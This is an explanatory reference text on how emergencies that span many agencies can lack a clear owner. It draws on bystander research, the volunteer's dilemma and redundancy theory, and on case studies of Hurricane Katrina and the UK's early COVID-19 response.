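# Ownership gaps and diffused responsibility in emergencies that cross jurisdictions

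## How an emergency can have many responsible bodies and no owner

Large emergencies seldom fall within the remit of one public body. A severe solar storm, for example, can disturb satellites, aircraft and electricity grids on the same day. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), a list of who handles which emergency, divides the response to such a storm among several departments according to what the storm damages. The Met Office, the national weather service, watches for the storm and assesses how bad it could be. The science department is responsible for satellite services, the transport department for aviation and the energy department for the grid in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland's own government is responsible for the grid there. No department is responsible for the storm as a whole. When it is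 unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, advises the Prime Minister on which department to choose and coordinates the response in the meantime. This works if somebody at the centre sees early enough that the separate problems belong to one event.

An ownership gap exists when no single body is both answerable for an emergency, or for a vital task within it, and able to act on it. In a blackout, for example, a minister may have to answer to Parliament but have no power to give orders to the grid's engineers, while a company with engineers on the spot may have no duty to the public. A country can have many bodies of each kind and still have no owner for the emergency.

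These gaps arise in five main ways. In mutual deferral, each body believes another has the lead, so the transport department waits for the energy department, which is waiting for it. An owner without authority has the title of lead but cannot direct the other bodies whose action is needed. The American plan in force when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005 came close to this. It created a "lead federal official" whose post, according to the Senate inquiry's chapter *Failures In National Response Plan*, had no basis in statute, although the law already provided for a different coordinating officer. An unassigned task is a necessary job that nobody has been assigned in an emergency that otherwise has a lead. After a solar storm, it might be working out which hospital's generator will run out of fuel first.

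Rival owners are bodies that each claim the lead and give conflicting directions. An engineer who receives one order to shut a line down and another to keep it running is no better off than one who receives no order. The last form is the untriggered plan, which names an owner but which nobody decides to activate. The plan's activation threshold may be vague, or the official who has to judge whether it has been met may hesitate.

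The five labels are this reference's own way of sorting the cases. Emergency planners do not use them as a set, and more than one can apply to the same emergency.

### Bystanders and volunteers

The best-known evidence on why capable people stand by comes from a laboratory experiment at New York University, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Each student sat alone in a small room and was asked to discuss the personal problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and fell silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not talk to the other listeners or find out whether any of them had gone for help. The experimenters measured how long she took to leave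 her room and report the seizure.

The main comparison covered 52 women, who differed in how many other people they believed were listening. Of those who thought they alone could hear the victim, 85% reported the fit before his voice cut out. With one other listener the figure was 62%, and with four others 31%. Average reporting times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The students who did not report the fit were not indifferent, and many had trembling hands and sweating palms and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. The supposed number of listeners predicted who would help, but personality tests did not. Darley and Latané attributed the pattern to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to do less because others could act. The group shares the duty to help and any later blame, and each person can suppose that somebody else is already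 helping.

The victim in this experiment, however, needed only one helper. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, the probability that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, a formula Darley and Latané supply. With the response rates at the end of the fit, it gives the victim about an 85% chance of help whether one, two or five people are listening. But help would have come later with more listeners. By 45 seconds, a lone listener had helped in about half the cases, while the calculation for groups of five shows no one helping by then.

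Later evidence from real conflicts is more encouraging. In 2019 Richard Philpot and colleagues published an analysis of surveillance-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander did something to help, even though intervening in a fight is risky, and help was more likely when more people were present. Part of the difference may be that bystanders in a street can watch one another react, whereas Darley and Latané deliberately prevented this and compared their set-up to an emergency whose witnesses are separated by walls.

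The seizure experiment cannot show how a ministry will behave. Unlike a student in a cubicle, a ministry has a legal remit, staff whose job is to watch for trouble, a budget to protect and lawyers who warn against exceeding its powers. At most, the experiment is a reason to check whether each body can see what the others are doing.

A stronger reason to expect trouble among organisations does not depend on psychology. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) describes a game in which a group needs only one member to act. Suppose there are *N* bodies. If any of them acts, they all gain *b*, but whoever acts also loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. They choose at the same moment, without consulting one another. Each body does best to act if no other body will, and to hold back if another will.

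Now suppose that all the bodies are alike and that each stays out with the same probability *q*. A body that acts receives *b* − *c* for certain. A body that stays out receives *b* unless all *N* − 1 others have stayed out too, so it can expect *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, since otherwise every body would pick the better one. Therefore

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

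Nobody acts when all *N* stay out, and the probability of that is

*q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

If the cost of acting is one-fifth of the benefit (*c*/*b* = 0.2), a body on its own would always act. With two bodies, each stays out 20% of the time and nobody acts in 4% of cases. With five, each stays out 67% of the time and nobody acts in about 13% of cases. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20%. However large the group, each body's expected payoff is *b* − *c*, the same as if it did the job itself.

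As predicted, each listener in the seizure experiment became less likely to help as the group grew, but the chance that nobody helped stayed near 15% instead of rising. *Let George Do It*, another paper on the game, acknowledges that many large groups do get such jobs done. The prediction also depends on the assumption that every volunteer bears the full burden. If volunteers can share the work, and each one's burden falls steeply as more join in, a larger group can be more likely to act.

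The same game also has *N* solutions that avoid this problem. In each one, a particular body acts and the rest stay out, so somebody always acts. Diekmann (1993) observes that players usually cannot reach these solutions without coordination. Naming a lead before the emergency provides that coordination, which is the simplest theoretical argument for having one.

### The case for duplication

There is also a respectable argument for overlap between agencies. The political scientist Martin Landau opened his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau explained that airliners are reliable because they are very redundant. He thought that government reformers, who tend to treat such overlap as waste, were removing the same kind of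 backup. He warned that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" would have no means of detecting error (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

The blog Farnam Street quotes an example from Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems* about a car with separate braking circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, and a fault in one does not affect the others, two circuits both fail one time in a hundred and three all fail one time in a thousand. By the same reasoning, if five public bodies each fail to respond with probability 0.2, independently of one another, all five fail with probability 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. The figure for five bodies in the volunteer's dilemma was 13%, more than 400 times as high.

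| Number of bodies | Nobody acts, if each counts on the rest | Nobody acts, if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 17% | 0.00001% |

Both calculations raise one body's probability of inaction to the power *N*. In Landau's, that probability stays at 0.2 however many bodies there are, because a brake circuit is no more likely to fail when the car has a second one. In Diekmann's, it rises from 20% with two bodies to 67% with five and 84% with ten, because each body counts on the others to act. Which result applies therefore depends on why bodies fail. If a health agency misses an outbreak because its laboratory made a mistake, a second agency with its own laboratory is a safeguard. If the first agency saw the outbreak but did nothing because it thought the matter was someone else's responsibility, adding a second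 may make things worse. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) argues that work on redundancy had long treated agencies' behavior as given, and so had overlooked the possibility that they leave the job to one another.

The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* makes the general point that redundancy can't reduce the chance of total failure below the chance that a single cause disables every part. A Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly fairly safely on one, yet a cloud of volcanic ash near Jakarta stopped all four engines of a British Airways flight. Five agencies that rely on the same mistaken briefing can likewise all fail at once.

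Duplication seems to suit watching for danger better than leading the response. Two bodies that both watch for danger can correct each other, and neither has much reason to stop. Leading the response takes a lot of resources and exposes a body to blame, so bodies are most tempted to leave that work to others.

### Many hands, and the regulatory commons

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Officials use this difficulty to excuse themselves. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will" proves too much, because if it cleared one person it would clear everyone. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014)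 criticises the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 for using phrases such as "information was not shared", from which reformers could not tell whose post needed redesigning. Thompson proposes appointing named overseers to monitor and fix an organisation's structure, so that people know whom to hold to account if it fails again, but admits the irony that this adds more hands. The philosophers Braham and van Hees have since distinguished a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The British division of responsibility for a solar storm is fragmented in this sense, and it leaves an ownership gap when an important feature has been assigned to nobody.

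In 2003 the law professor William Buzbee used the idea of a "regulatory commons" to explain why a danger can go unclaimed for years before anything goes wrong. His account challenged the common assumption among lawyers and economists that governments regulate too much. It borrows from the story of herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding one more animal while all share the damage, but Buzbee focused on the officials who might have stopped them. When many legislators and regulators could take up a problem, each has an incentive to ignore it, and even a widely recognised problem may go unaddressed. This is close to the volunteer's dilemma, except that it lasts for years and no alarm forces a decision. A long list of bodies with some power over a danger is therefore weak evidence that any of them is dealing with it.

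### Unity of command, unified command and the lead agency

Two of the terms emergency managers use for preventing these failures are easily confused. FEMA's *Lesson 3*, part of a training course from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, compares them. One is unity of command, the rule that each responder answers to exactly one superior. It is meant to spare a firefighter or a medic from conflicting instructions, but it does not settle which organisation the person at the top should come from.

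Unified command addresses the problem of rival owners. Bodies with separate legal powers agree on one set of objectives and run one operation together, without giving up their authority or accountability. FEMA recommends it where an incident involves several jurisdictions or agencies. Each firefighter still has one boss, but the chain of command ends in a small group instead of one commander. Unified command and the one-boss rule both belong to the incident command system, the standard American structure for running an emergency on the ground, which grew out of wildfire fighting. Unified command depends on the rivals agreeing, because it includes no superior who can break a tie.

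A lead agency is the body named in law or in a plan to run or coordinate the response to a type of emergency. FEMA kept its designation as lead agency for the national response plan when Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Response Framework*. Britain's equivalent is the lead government department. It must identify which other departments are needed, make sure that roles are clear and coordinate the work, but the UK Government states that the lead department does not take sole responsibility for the risk. Each minister remains accountable to Parliament for his or her own department. The lead can also change during an emergency. Under the 2023 list of lead departments, the environment department led the response to a flood in England and the housing department led the recovery.

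Naming a lead therefore does much to reduce mutual deferral, because everybody knows who should act next. It does less to solve the problem of authority, since a lead whose job is to coordinate can ask, persuade and convene, but may find that the only body with the right equipment has other priorities.

It also leaves open who decides that the emergency has begun. The UK Government's *The Amber Book* (2025), the manual for crisis management in central government, describes three tiers of response. Local services deal with most emergencies alone, a lead department steps in when they need national help, and in the gravest emergencies the Cabinet Office coordinates the whole government through its crisis mechanism, COBR. Each step up requires somebody to judge that events have outgrown the tier below. That judgement is easy after an explosion, but the manual also describes "rising tide" crises,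 which build over days, weeks or months, such as an outbreak of a new infectious disease in another country. In a crisis like that, there may be no single day when the need to step up is obvious.

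## Hurricane Katrina, 2005: city, state and federal government each waiting for another

Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf coast of the United States on Monday, August 29, 2005. Its storm surge rose as high as 27 feet, the levees around New Orleans gave way, and within about eighteen hours water covered some 80% of the city. The White House review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), reported 1,330 deaths and damage across nearly 93,000 square miles, an area about the size of Great Britain. More than 70,000 people were still in New Orleans when it flooded, and many spent days on rooftops, on highway ramps or in public buildings before anyone evacuated them. Two days before the storm arrived, the National Weather Service had predicted that a category 4 or 5 hurricane would hit New Orleans, whose levees could withstand roughly a category 3.

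### A system that waits to be asked

American law leaves most disasters to the states. Under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law, the federal government pays for help once a governor has said that the state cannot cope and the President has declared an emergency, according to *Military Operations*, a chapter of the Senate inquiry's report on the storm. A parish (Louisiana's term for a county) then sends its request to the state. The state's coordinating officer passes it to FEMA's federal coordinating officer, who assigns the job to a federal agency that has the means to do it.

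A request for soldiers passes through more levels. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of the House select committee that investigated the response, traces such a request through a defense coordinating officer, a military task force, Northern Command, the office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff. Each stage checks that the military can do the job and that the law allows it. FEMA cannot shorten the process by giving an order. It sends the Pentagon a "mission assignment", which the Pentagon treats as a request because it holds that no official from another department may enter the military chain of command. Before the storm formed, FEMA therefore already had responsibility without authority where troops were concerned.

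In what emergency managers call a "pull" system, the federal government waits for a state to request help before sending it. This suits most disasters, since the state usually knows what it needs, but it breaks down when the storm leaves officials unable to ask. In 1992, federal help was slow to reach South Florida after Hurricane Andrew. After Hurricane Iniki later that year, FEMA sent supplies to the Hawaiian island of Kauai before local officials had asked, and the response went better.

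The National Response Plan of December 2004 tried to make the second approach, a "push" system, available on demand. Under its Catastrophic Incident Annex, federal agencies were to send help without waiting for requests, on the assumption that nobody would have a reliable picture of the damage for 24 to 48 hours. Washington still had to notify states and coordinate with them, and governors kept their authority. The annex took effect only if the Secretary of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff when Katrina struck, activated it.

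Chertoff never invoked the annex. The day after landfall, he declared Katrina an "incident of national significance", a lower designation. A group of senior officials meant to plan several days ahead first met about 36 hours after landfall, although White House staff had pressed over the weekend for it to meet. His department later argued that the annex applied only to disasters that come with little or no notice. The Select Committee replied that the text says only that a catastrophe *may* come that way. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found the plan ambiguous about what counted as a catastrophic incident, so the department's reading was not absurd, and a careful official could have hesitated to activate the annex.

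It is harder to say how much the annex would have changed. FEMA had already moved more supplies into the region than ever before, including about 11 million litres of water and 6 million ready-to-eat meals. Jeff Smith, Louisiana's coordinating officer, believed that invoking the annex would have brought federal troops days earlier. But the military chapter of the House report concluded that the annex, as written, would have delayed active-duty forces even if Chertoff had used it, because it did not specify whether the federal government should count on local responders for the first two or three days. The case for the annex is stronger for buses and boats. FEMA's teams did not begin planning the evacuation of the flooded city until Tuesday evening, and the vehicles did not arrive in large numbers until Thursday. An instruction on Saturday to anticipate the city's needs might have started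 that planning sooner.

Without the instruction, federal staff in the field had to guess. State and local officials asked for particular supplies on conference calls and believed that they had made a request, but FEMA's staff did nothing because they expected a written one to follow. Elsewhere officials broke the rules and it worked. Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency director, sent search teams, water and ice into Mississippi and told Bill Carwile, FEMA's official there, that "the paper work can follow". In Louisiana FEMA hired more than 100 ambulances that the state had not requested. Anyone who acted this way risked sending supplies that would have been more useful elsewhere, or duplicating somebody else's at a cost of millions. This risk is the private cost that makes each player in the volunteer's dilemma hold back.

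### The Superdome, the Cloverleaf and the Convention Center

City officials in New Orleans knew that about 100,000 residents had no means of leaving on their own. On Sunday morning, less than a day before landfall, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered everyone to leave, but the city's buses took those without cars only as far as the Superdome, a covered stadium that served as the refuge of last resort. In April 2005 the state had made its transportation department responsible for arranging evacuation transport. The department's head, Johnny Bradberry, had signed the agreement that gave it this duty, but he thought the department was unsuited to the job because it had no vehicles or drivers of its own. There is no sign that he told anyone outside the department about this concern before the storm.

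At the Superdome, police and National Guard officers were in the same building and could talk face to face. Colonel Mark Mouton and Lieutenant Colonel Jacques Thibodeaux, who ran security there for the Guard, told House investigators that the police had the lead and the Guard was supporting them. Deputy Chief Lonnie Swain, the senior police officer present, told them the reverse. City officials backed Swain, reasoning that a state force would naturally be in charge of a state-owned stadium. This is an unusually clear case of mutual deferral. Both sides were speaking two months later, when neither had much reason to say it had been in charge, so their accounts may overstate how firmly each held its view at the time. But Scott Wells, a FEMA official who arrived on the Wednesday, also reported finding "nobody in charge, and no unified command". Nobody was collecting requests for supplies, ranking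 them and passing them on.

A medical triage centre opened on Wednesday, August 31, at the Cloverleaf, a highway interchange that had stayed dry, and helicopters and boats began leaving people beside the centre. The crowd grew to between 6,000 and 7,000. Ralph Mitchell and Joseph Booth of the Louisiana State Police were there with as many as 60 state officers and some Guard troops, but the two men told the Select Committee that they did not know who was in command or which agency had set up the triage centre. Rescuers finished clearing the site on Saturday, September 3.

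People walked to the Convention Center because it stood on higher ground. The National Guard later estimated the crowd at about 19,000. The people there had no power, food or water, and no public body tried to take command until a rescue mission arrived on Friday, September 2, four days after landfall. Mayor Ray Nagin testified that the city had opened the building as a second refuge, but no official whom the House investigators interviewed would accept responsibility for running it as a shelter.

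Handovers of responsibility could also go badly. Phil Parr, a FEMA official at the Superdome, spent most of Tuesday night with a Guard officer planning a helicopter evacuation that they thought would take 30 hours. Meanwhile, Governor Kathleen Blanco had told the head of the Louisiana Guard, Major General Bennett Landreneau, to ask the active-duty army for help. Landreneau went straight to Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, without FEMA's knowledge, and then told his officers at the stadium to stop planning because Honoré would be taking charge. Parr testified that this delayed the evacuation by 24 hours. That is his own estimate, and his plan needed at least nine helicopters when the Guard had three. Still, for some hours there were two plans to evacuate the stadium, and the officers who had made the first were no longer working on it.

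The rescues went better than their organisation would suggest. The Coast Guard and the Louisiana Guard flew under separate commands, which Captain Bruce Jones, who ran the Coast Guard's flights, defended as a sensible way to divide the work. Together the two services reported more than 58,000 rescues by air and water. But nobody was responsible for deciding where to take people after crews lifted them off roofs, so crews left them on whatever high ground was near, and some people spent days there without food or water. Army and FEMA officials also visited hospitals, said they would return, and did not.

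### Two armies and three federal commands

The National Guard is each state's military force. It answers to the governor unless the President takes it into federal service, while active-duty troops always answer to the President. Federal troops, including Guard troops in federal service, generally may not do police work. A governor who hands over the Guard therefore loses both command of it and its help with policing, when looting may be among the worst problems.

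By September 2 the two forces were working side by side in Louisiana under Landreneau and Honoré. That day, aboard Air Force One, President George W. Bush urged Blanco to put her Guard under federal command, according to *DoD Disaster Response* (2007), a military study, and she declined. The White House then proposed that Honoré take a commission in the Louisiana Guard and command both federal troops for the President and Guard troops for Blanco, who would have kept her authority over the Guard. On September 3 she turned this down too, and agreed only to a single commander for the federal forces.

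The troop numbers in the Select Committee's report do not fit well with its claim that the refusal delayed the arrival of active-duty troops. Active-duty strength was 4,631 on the day she refused, 10,952 the next day and 15,204 the day after. Bargaining over command may have caused delays earlier in the week, but the slow start of August 30 and 31 came before Bush had made either offer. The Guard did not wait for the command dispute to be settled. States lent one another troops under a mutual-aid compact, often completing the paperwork later, and by September 8 about 50,000 Guard members were on duty along the coast. Nobody was responsible for that effort as a whole. It worked through direct requests from one state to another, and officials at every level praised it. Paul McHale, the assistant defense secretary responsible for homeland defense, called the military's command and control "workable,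 but not unified", which seems fair.

The civilian side of the federal government was no more united. Smith told Congress that there were "literally three separate Federal commands". The first was the office of the federal coordinating officer, Bill Lokey, which worked jointly with the state. The second belonged to the Principal Federal Official, the plan's "lead federal official". On Tuesday evening Chertoff gave that post to FEMA's director, Michael Brown, whom he described as his "battlefield commander", although under the plan the holder does not direct the other federal officials. Brown's successor, Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard, set up in New Orleans and did direct operations. The department later realised that he could not legally spend federal disaster money, and made him coordinating officer as well. The third command was Honoré's task force, which took requests directly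 from parishes. Lokey complained that this broke the rules but also praised Honoré for "doing what had to be done to get things moving".

Washington had been warned. In April 2005 a national exercise had produced the same confusion between the two civilian posts.

### Three states, one storm

Alabama's emergency centre tracked requests in a log called EM-2000. Counties typed in what they needed, the centre assigned each request to a desk, and the desk marked it complete. House investigators read the entries, some of which appear here.

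| Request | Logged | Marked complete |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile police: vehicles for search and rescue | August 29, 9:30 p.m. | August 29, 10:41 p.m. |
| Baldwin County: five generators for water wells | August 29, 6:41 p.m. | August 30, 9:16 a.m. |
| State: 40 truckloads of ice and 40 of water from a supplier | August 29 | August 30, by 2 p.m. |
| Monroe County: shelter supplies from FEMA | August 30 | September 5 |
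| Mobile County: four FEMA staff | August 29 | September 21 |

Katrina hit Alabama least, which limits its value as an example of clear ownership. The Select Committee reports two hurricane-related deaths there, and both coastal counties kept their emergency centres running. Working phones also made orderly records much easier to keep. Comparing the five requests in the table is more useful, because the same storm produced them all and the same system recorded them. Those that depended on FEMA were slower, taking days or weeks. Part of that gap may reflect reasonable priorities, since FEMA was short of staff and Louisiana needed them more.

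Mississippi makes a fairer comparison with Louisiana. The surge wrecked its coast. Hancock and Pearl River counties lost their emergency centres, and the town of Waveland lost all its public buildings and the supplies it had set aside for the storm. Yet state and federal officials there formed a unified command quickly. That summer Robert Latham, the state's emergency director, had trained in the incident command system with his senior staff and most of the county directors. Carwile and another FEMA official who would work with them had also trained in it that summer, separately from the state group. Both Latham and Carwile credited the training. They were praising their own preparation, but in Louisiana, according to Wells, a consultant's staff were teaching the system to state officials on the Tuesday and Wednesday after landfall.

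Who was in charge in Louisiana remains in dispute. Brown called the state "dysfunctional" and said that he could not work out who ran its emergency centre. Smith called this "just plain bull" and produced a photograph of himself beside Lokey, who agreed that the two had worked closely throughout. The House investigators tried to settle this by listening to recordings of the centre's conference calls with the parishes. Before landfall the calls were orderly and Smith was plainly running them. But the calls stopped on Monday morning, when the parishes lost their phones, and did not resume until September 9, so the recordings do not show who was in charge in the crucial days after landfall.

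Mississippi did better than Louisiana, but it did not have a large flooded city from which tens of thousands of people had to be rescued by boat and helicopter. A comparison of three states, each hit differently, cannot separate the effect of training from that of the flood. It gives some support to the view that settling command beforehand helps, but does not show by how much.

### Ownership or sheer scale

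In February 2006, GAO's head, David Walker, emphasized to Congress that the government had put nobody in charge of the overall federal response before the storm arrived, despite clear warnings. Neither Chertoff nor anyone he appointed filled the role afterwards. Walker's *Statement by Comptroller General David M. Walker on GAO's Preliminary Observations* (2006) adds that GAO had recommended in 1993, after Hurricane Andrew, that the President choose a senior White House official to oversee catastrophe preparation and response. Walker told reporters that this advice went unheeded. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the findings as premature, unprofessional and full of mistakes, according to PBS News Hour's *Report Finds Federal Leadership Lacking in Wake of Katrina* (2006).

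Several people who were there thought all this missed the main point. Lokey accepted that unity of command had suffered, but blamed the size of the catastrophe and a set of practical obstacles. Parr said that some chaos occurs in any disaster, and both men said the storm had overwhelmed the federal government as well as the state. There is plenty of evidence for their view. Katrina knocked out more than 3 million phone lines and crippled 38 emergency call centres. Louisiana's emergency centre had about 40 full-time trained staff, or 20 to a shift, and its main room, meant for 50 people, held 200. FEMA's mobile command post, a giant trailer that could have linked its people in the Superdome to the outside world, was too big to get into the flooded city. Money for training FEMA's national response teams together had run out in 2003, so the teams existed only as lists of names until the week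 they deployed.

Broken communications also delayed the most important news, that a levee had failed. Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA press officer in New Orleans, heard about the failure at about 11 on Monday morning and saw the breach from a helicopter that evening. His report reached the White House shortly after midnight, but officials there did not treat it as confirmed until about 6:30 on Tuesday. Ken Rapuano, the deputy homeland security adviser, said that earlier confirmation would have changed nothing. That is hard to accept, since federal officials first decided to find buses on Tuesday, when Parr saw the water reach the stadium.

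The phone failures do not explain everything, though. The police and the Guard at the Superdome did not need phones to settle who was in charge. Before landfall, Chertoff made his choices in Washington, where the phones worked and he had the forecast. Even the delay over the levees was partly a failure of ownership, because the report did get through, but other reports conflicted with it and for a time nobody felt able to believe it.

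Clearer responsibilities, however, would not have supplied trained staff to an emergency centre that had none, or fixed a trailer that was too wide. The evidence is more mixed than the Select Committee's description of Katrina as "primarily a failure of initiative". Unclear ownership did the most damage in the days before landfall, when there was still time to line up buses, and at the few sites where responders were present but idle. Lack of capacity mattered more in the first two days after landfall. The two problems also made each other worse, since overwhelmed people are poor at working out who should do what.

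### The repairs

The Department of Homeland Security first revised parts of the plan in May 2006, to say that the Secretary declares and manages incidents of national significance, including catastrophes. GAO's *Catastrophic Disasters* (2006) judged that this had not fully resolved the conflict between the two federal posts. The Secretary could now appoint one person to both posts after a natural disaster, but did not have to, and could not do so after a terrorist attack.

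Congress went further that October with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act. The act kept FEMA inside the department but restricted the Secretary's power to strip away its functions. It made FEMA's head the President's principal adviser on emergency management, with direct access in a crisis, and required that person to have real experience in the field. Most important here, it wrote the push principle into the Stafford Act, so the President may send help to save lives without a specific request from a state. Officials no longer have a legal excuse for waiting, but somebody must still decide to act, and an official who is unsure whether a storm is bad enough can hesitate under the new law much as Chertoff did under the annex.

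The arrangement that Blanco turned down has become standard. The defense authorisation act for 2012 made a dual-status commander, one officer who commands both federal troops and the Guard, the usual choice when the two forces help civil authorities in the same state. The governor must still consent. New York and New Jersey each had such a commander during Hurricane Sandy in October 2012, and there was no repeat of the public struggle over who would control the Guard, though some active-duty units in New York worked outside the arrangement. President Barack Obama declared major disasters in both states within about a day of landfall, and FEMA already had people and supplies in place.

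Sandy was an easier test than Katrina because the state governments it struck could still request help, but Hurricane Maria was not. Maria crossed Puerto Rico in September 2017 and knocked out nearly all of the island's power and most of its communications. FEMA's legal authority was far clearer than in 2005, and the agency did send supplies without waiting for requests. But it had already sent much of its workforce to two earlier hurricanes, and it admitted in its own review that it had underestimated how much food and water the island would need. Lokey and Parr had faced a similar problem during Katrina.

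The federal role in disasters is under debate again. In January 2025 President Donald Trump set up a council to review FEMA and asked it, among other things, whether the agency could support the states instead of displacing their control. In an order that March he stated that preparedness is best "owned and managed" by states, localities and even individuals, and in June he said he wanted to start phasing out FEMA after that year's hurricane season. A bipartisan House bill would instead take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security and have its head report directly to the President, an arrangement similar to the one GAO had asked for in 1993. Neither approach had prevailed by the start of 2026. Moving more of the work to the states would suit most disasters, as the pull system always has, but a storm on Katrina's scale would still need federal officials with the trucks, staff and willingness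 to act before a governor could ask for help.

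## The first months of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom and the United States

Hurricane Katrina struck one region, so the rest of the country could send troops, buses and water. COVID-19 spread through every part of Britain and the United States within weeks, so the argument over who was in charge took place largely inside the national governments. Both governments had made their health departments responsible for pandemics, but moved the lead role elsewhere in the early weeks of 2020, while infections were still rising.

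### How the British health department came to own pandemics

Under the lead government department model, British governments give each type of emergency to the department that handles the subject in ordinary times. The transport department is responsible for rail accidents and the environment department for floods. The Department of Health and Social Care had to prepare for a pandemic, lead the response and manage the recovery. It sponsored most of the scientific committees on infectious disease, and its agency Public Health England watched for outbreaks and traced the contacts of infected people.

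Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in *Module 1 report*, on the country's preparedness, that the Cabinet Office had little control over what departments did to prepare. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning staff from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the unit mainly coordinated other departments' preparations and was not in charge of them. A committee of ministers had once given this work the Prime Minister's backing, but it last met in February 2017, and the government formally abolished it in July 2019. When the virus arrived six months later, no group of ministers was overseeing preparations across government.

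Two of the health department's planning boards dealt with influenza pandemics, and their work overlapped. Emma Reed, the department's director of emergency preparedness and health protection, co-chaired one. She told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her, and that she knew of no conversations about border closures or self-isolation. Britain therefore had a lead for pandemics but had not assigned anyone to several of the measures it would need within months.

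### Four reasons against a single department

Hallett concluded that no single department can own an emergency that disrupts the whole country, and gave four reasons. The model assigns risks by subject, so a pandemic belongs to the health department even if it also causes an economic and social crisis that doctors cannot solve. A department that must oversee hospitals and social care every day is also unlikely to manage the huge job of coordinating every other department. Preparing for such an emergency means choosing between the reasonable aims of different departments, and no department can settle a dispute it is part of. Finally, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services, so someone at the centre has to work with three other governments.

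Hallett uses the border as an example of a dispute between departments. If health officials decided that the country needed permanent facilities there to keep diseases out, they would need the Home Office to build them but could not direct it to do so. The Foreign Office and the trade department might reasonably object to the effect on travel and commerce. If the health department also wanted financial support for people and businesses during a pandemic, the Treasury might reasonably object to the cost. The health department was an owner without authority over the other departments, much like FEMA when it needed soldiers from the Pentagon.

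These reasons are better evidence of what a health department cannot do than of how well another body would do it. Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office to take over because it acts with the Prime Minister's authority and can make departments work together. But it has far fewer doctors and epidemiologists and, like a health department, it has other work.

The government's Crisis Capabilities Review of February 2022, which Hallett quotes, had already judged that the model was "enjoying mixed success" and could stall in novel crises that did not fit neatly within one department. It found that departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility and that "at times the Cabinet Office is reluctant to relinquish it". The first problem leaves bodies waiting for each other to act and the second leaves more than one claiming to be in charge, so reforms aimed at only one could make the other worse.

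### January to March 2020

The health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the first COBR meetings on the virus in January and February because his department had the lead. He later told the Inquiry that the department had been doing things that other departments or the centre should have done. But Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his evening notes that in January Hancock was "desperate to own & lead" the response, according to the Inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). Both men may be right, since a minister can want the lead and still lack the powers that go with it.

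A minister in that position also has a motive to make everything appear under control. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports Hallett's findings that Hancock gave Downing Street and the Cabinet Office a false impression of how well his department could cope, and that its most senior civil servant, Sir Chris Wormald, did not correct it. Limited testing made matters worse because nobody could see how far the virus had already spread. In a statement on the findings, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" (*Module 2 Report*). The model itself was partly at fault, because it left the centre relying on the lead department's account of its own performance when no committee of ministers existed to check it.

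According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the governments in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast relied too heavily on London to lead, although they had held power over health in their own territories since 1999. Scotland opened its crisis room on January 29, and Wales convened its emergency group on February 4. Northern Ireland did not activate its central crisis arrangements until March 16. It had trained more than 800 civil servants to run them in case of a no-deal Brexit, but by March 17 only one person had volunteered. The crisis hub began work on March 26, three days after the UK went into lockdown. Northern Ireland had left its plan unused for most of the critical period, and activating it did not immediately produce the staff to run it.

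The main criticism of all four governments is that they locked down too late. By March 13 they could tell that the true number of cases was several times higher than they had thought. On March 16 the UK government advised people to avoid contact with others, and on March 23 it ordered them to stay at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the order should have come a week earlier, and cited modelling that estimated this would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave, up to July 1, 2020. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reported that the calculation assumes a lockdown on March 16 or immediately afterwards.

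A week can matter that much because each infected person infects others. If cases double every three and a half days, they quadruple during a week's delay. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the figure comes from a model and depends on how far people had already changed their behaviour after the advice of March 16. The Inquiry also thought that earlier, milder restrictions might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. If so, the comparison with a lockdown on March 16 leaves out the best option.

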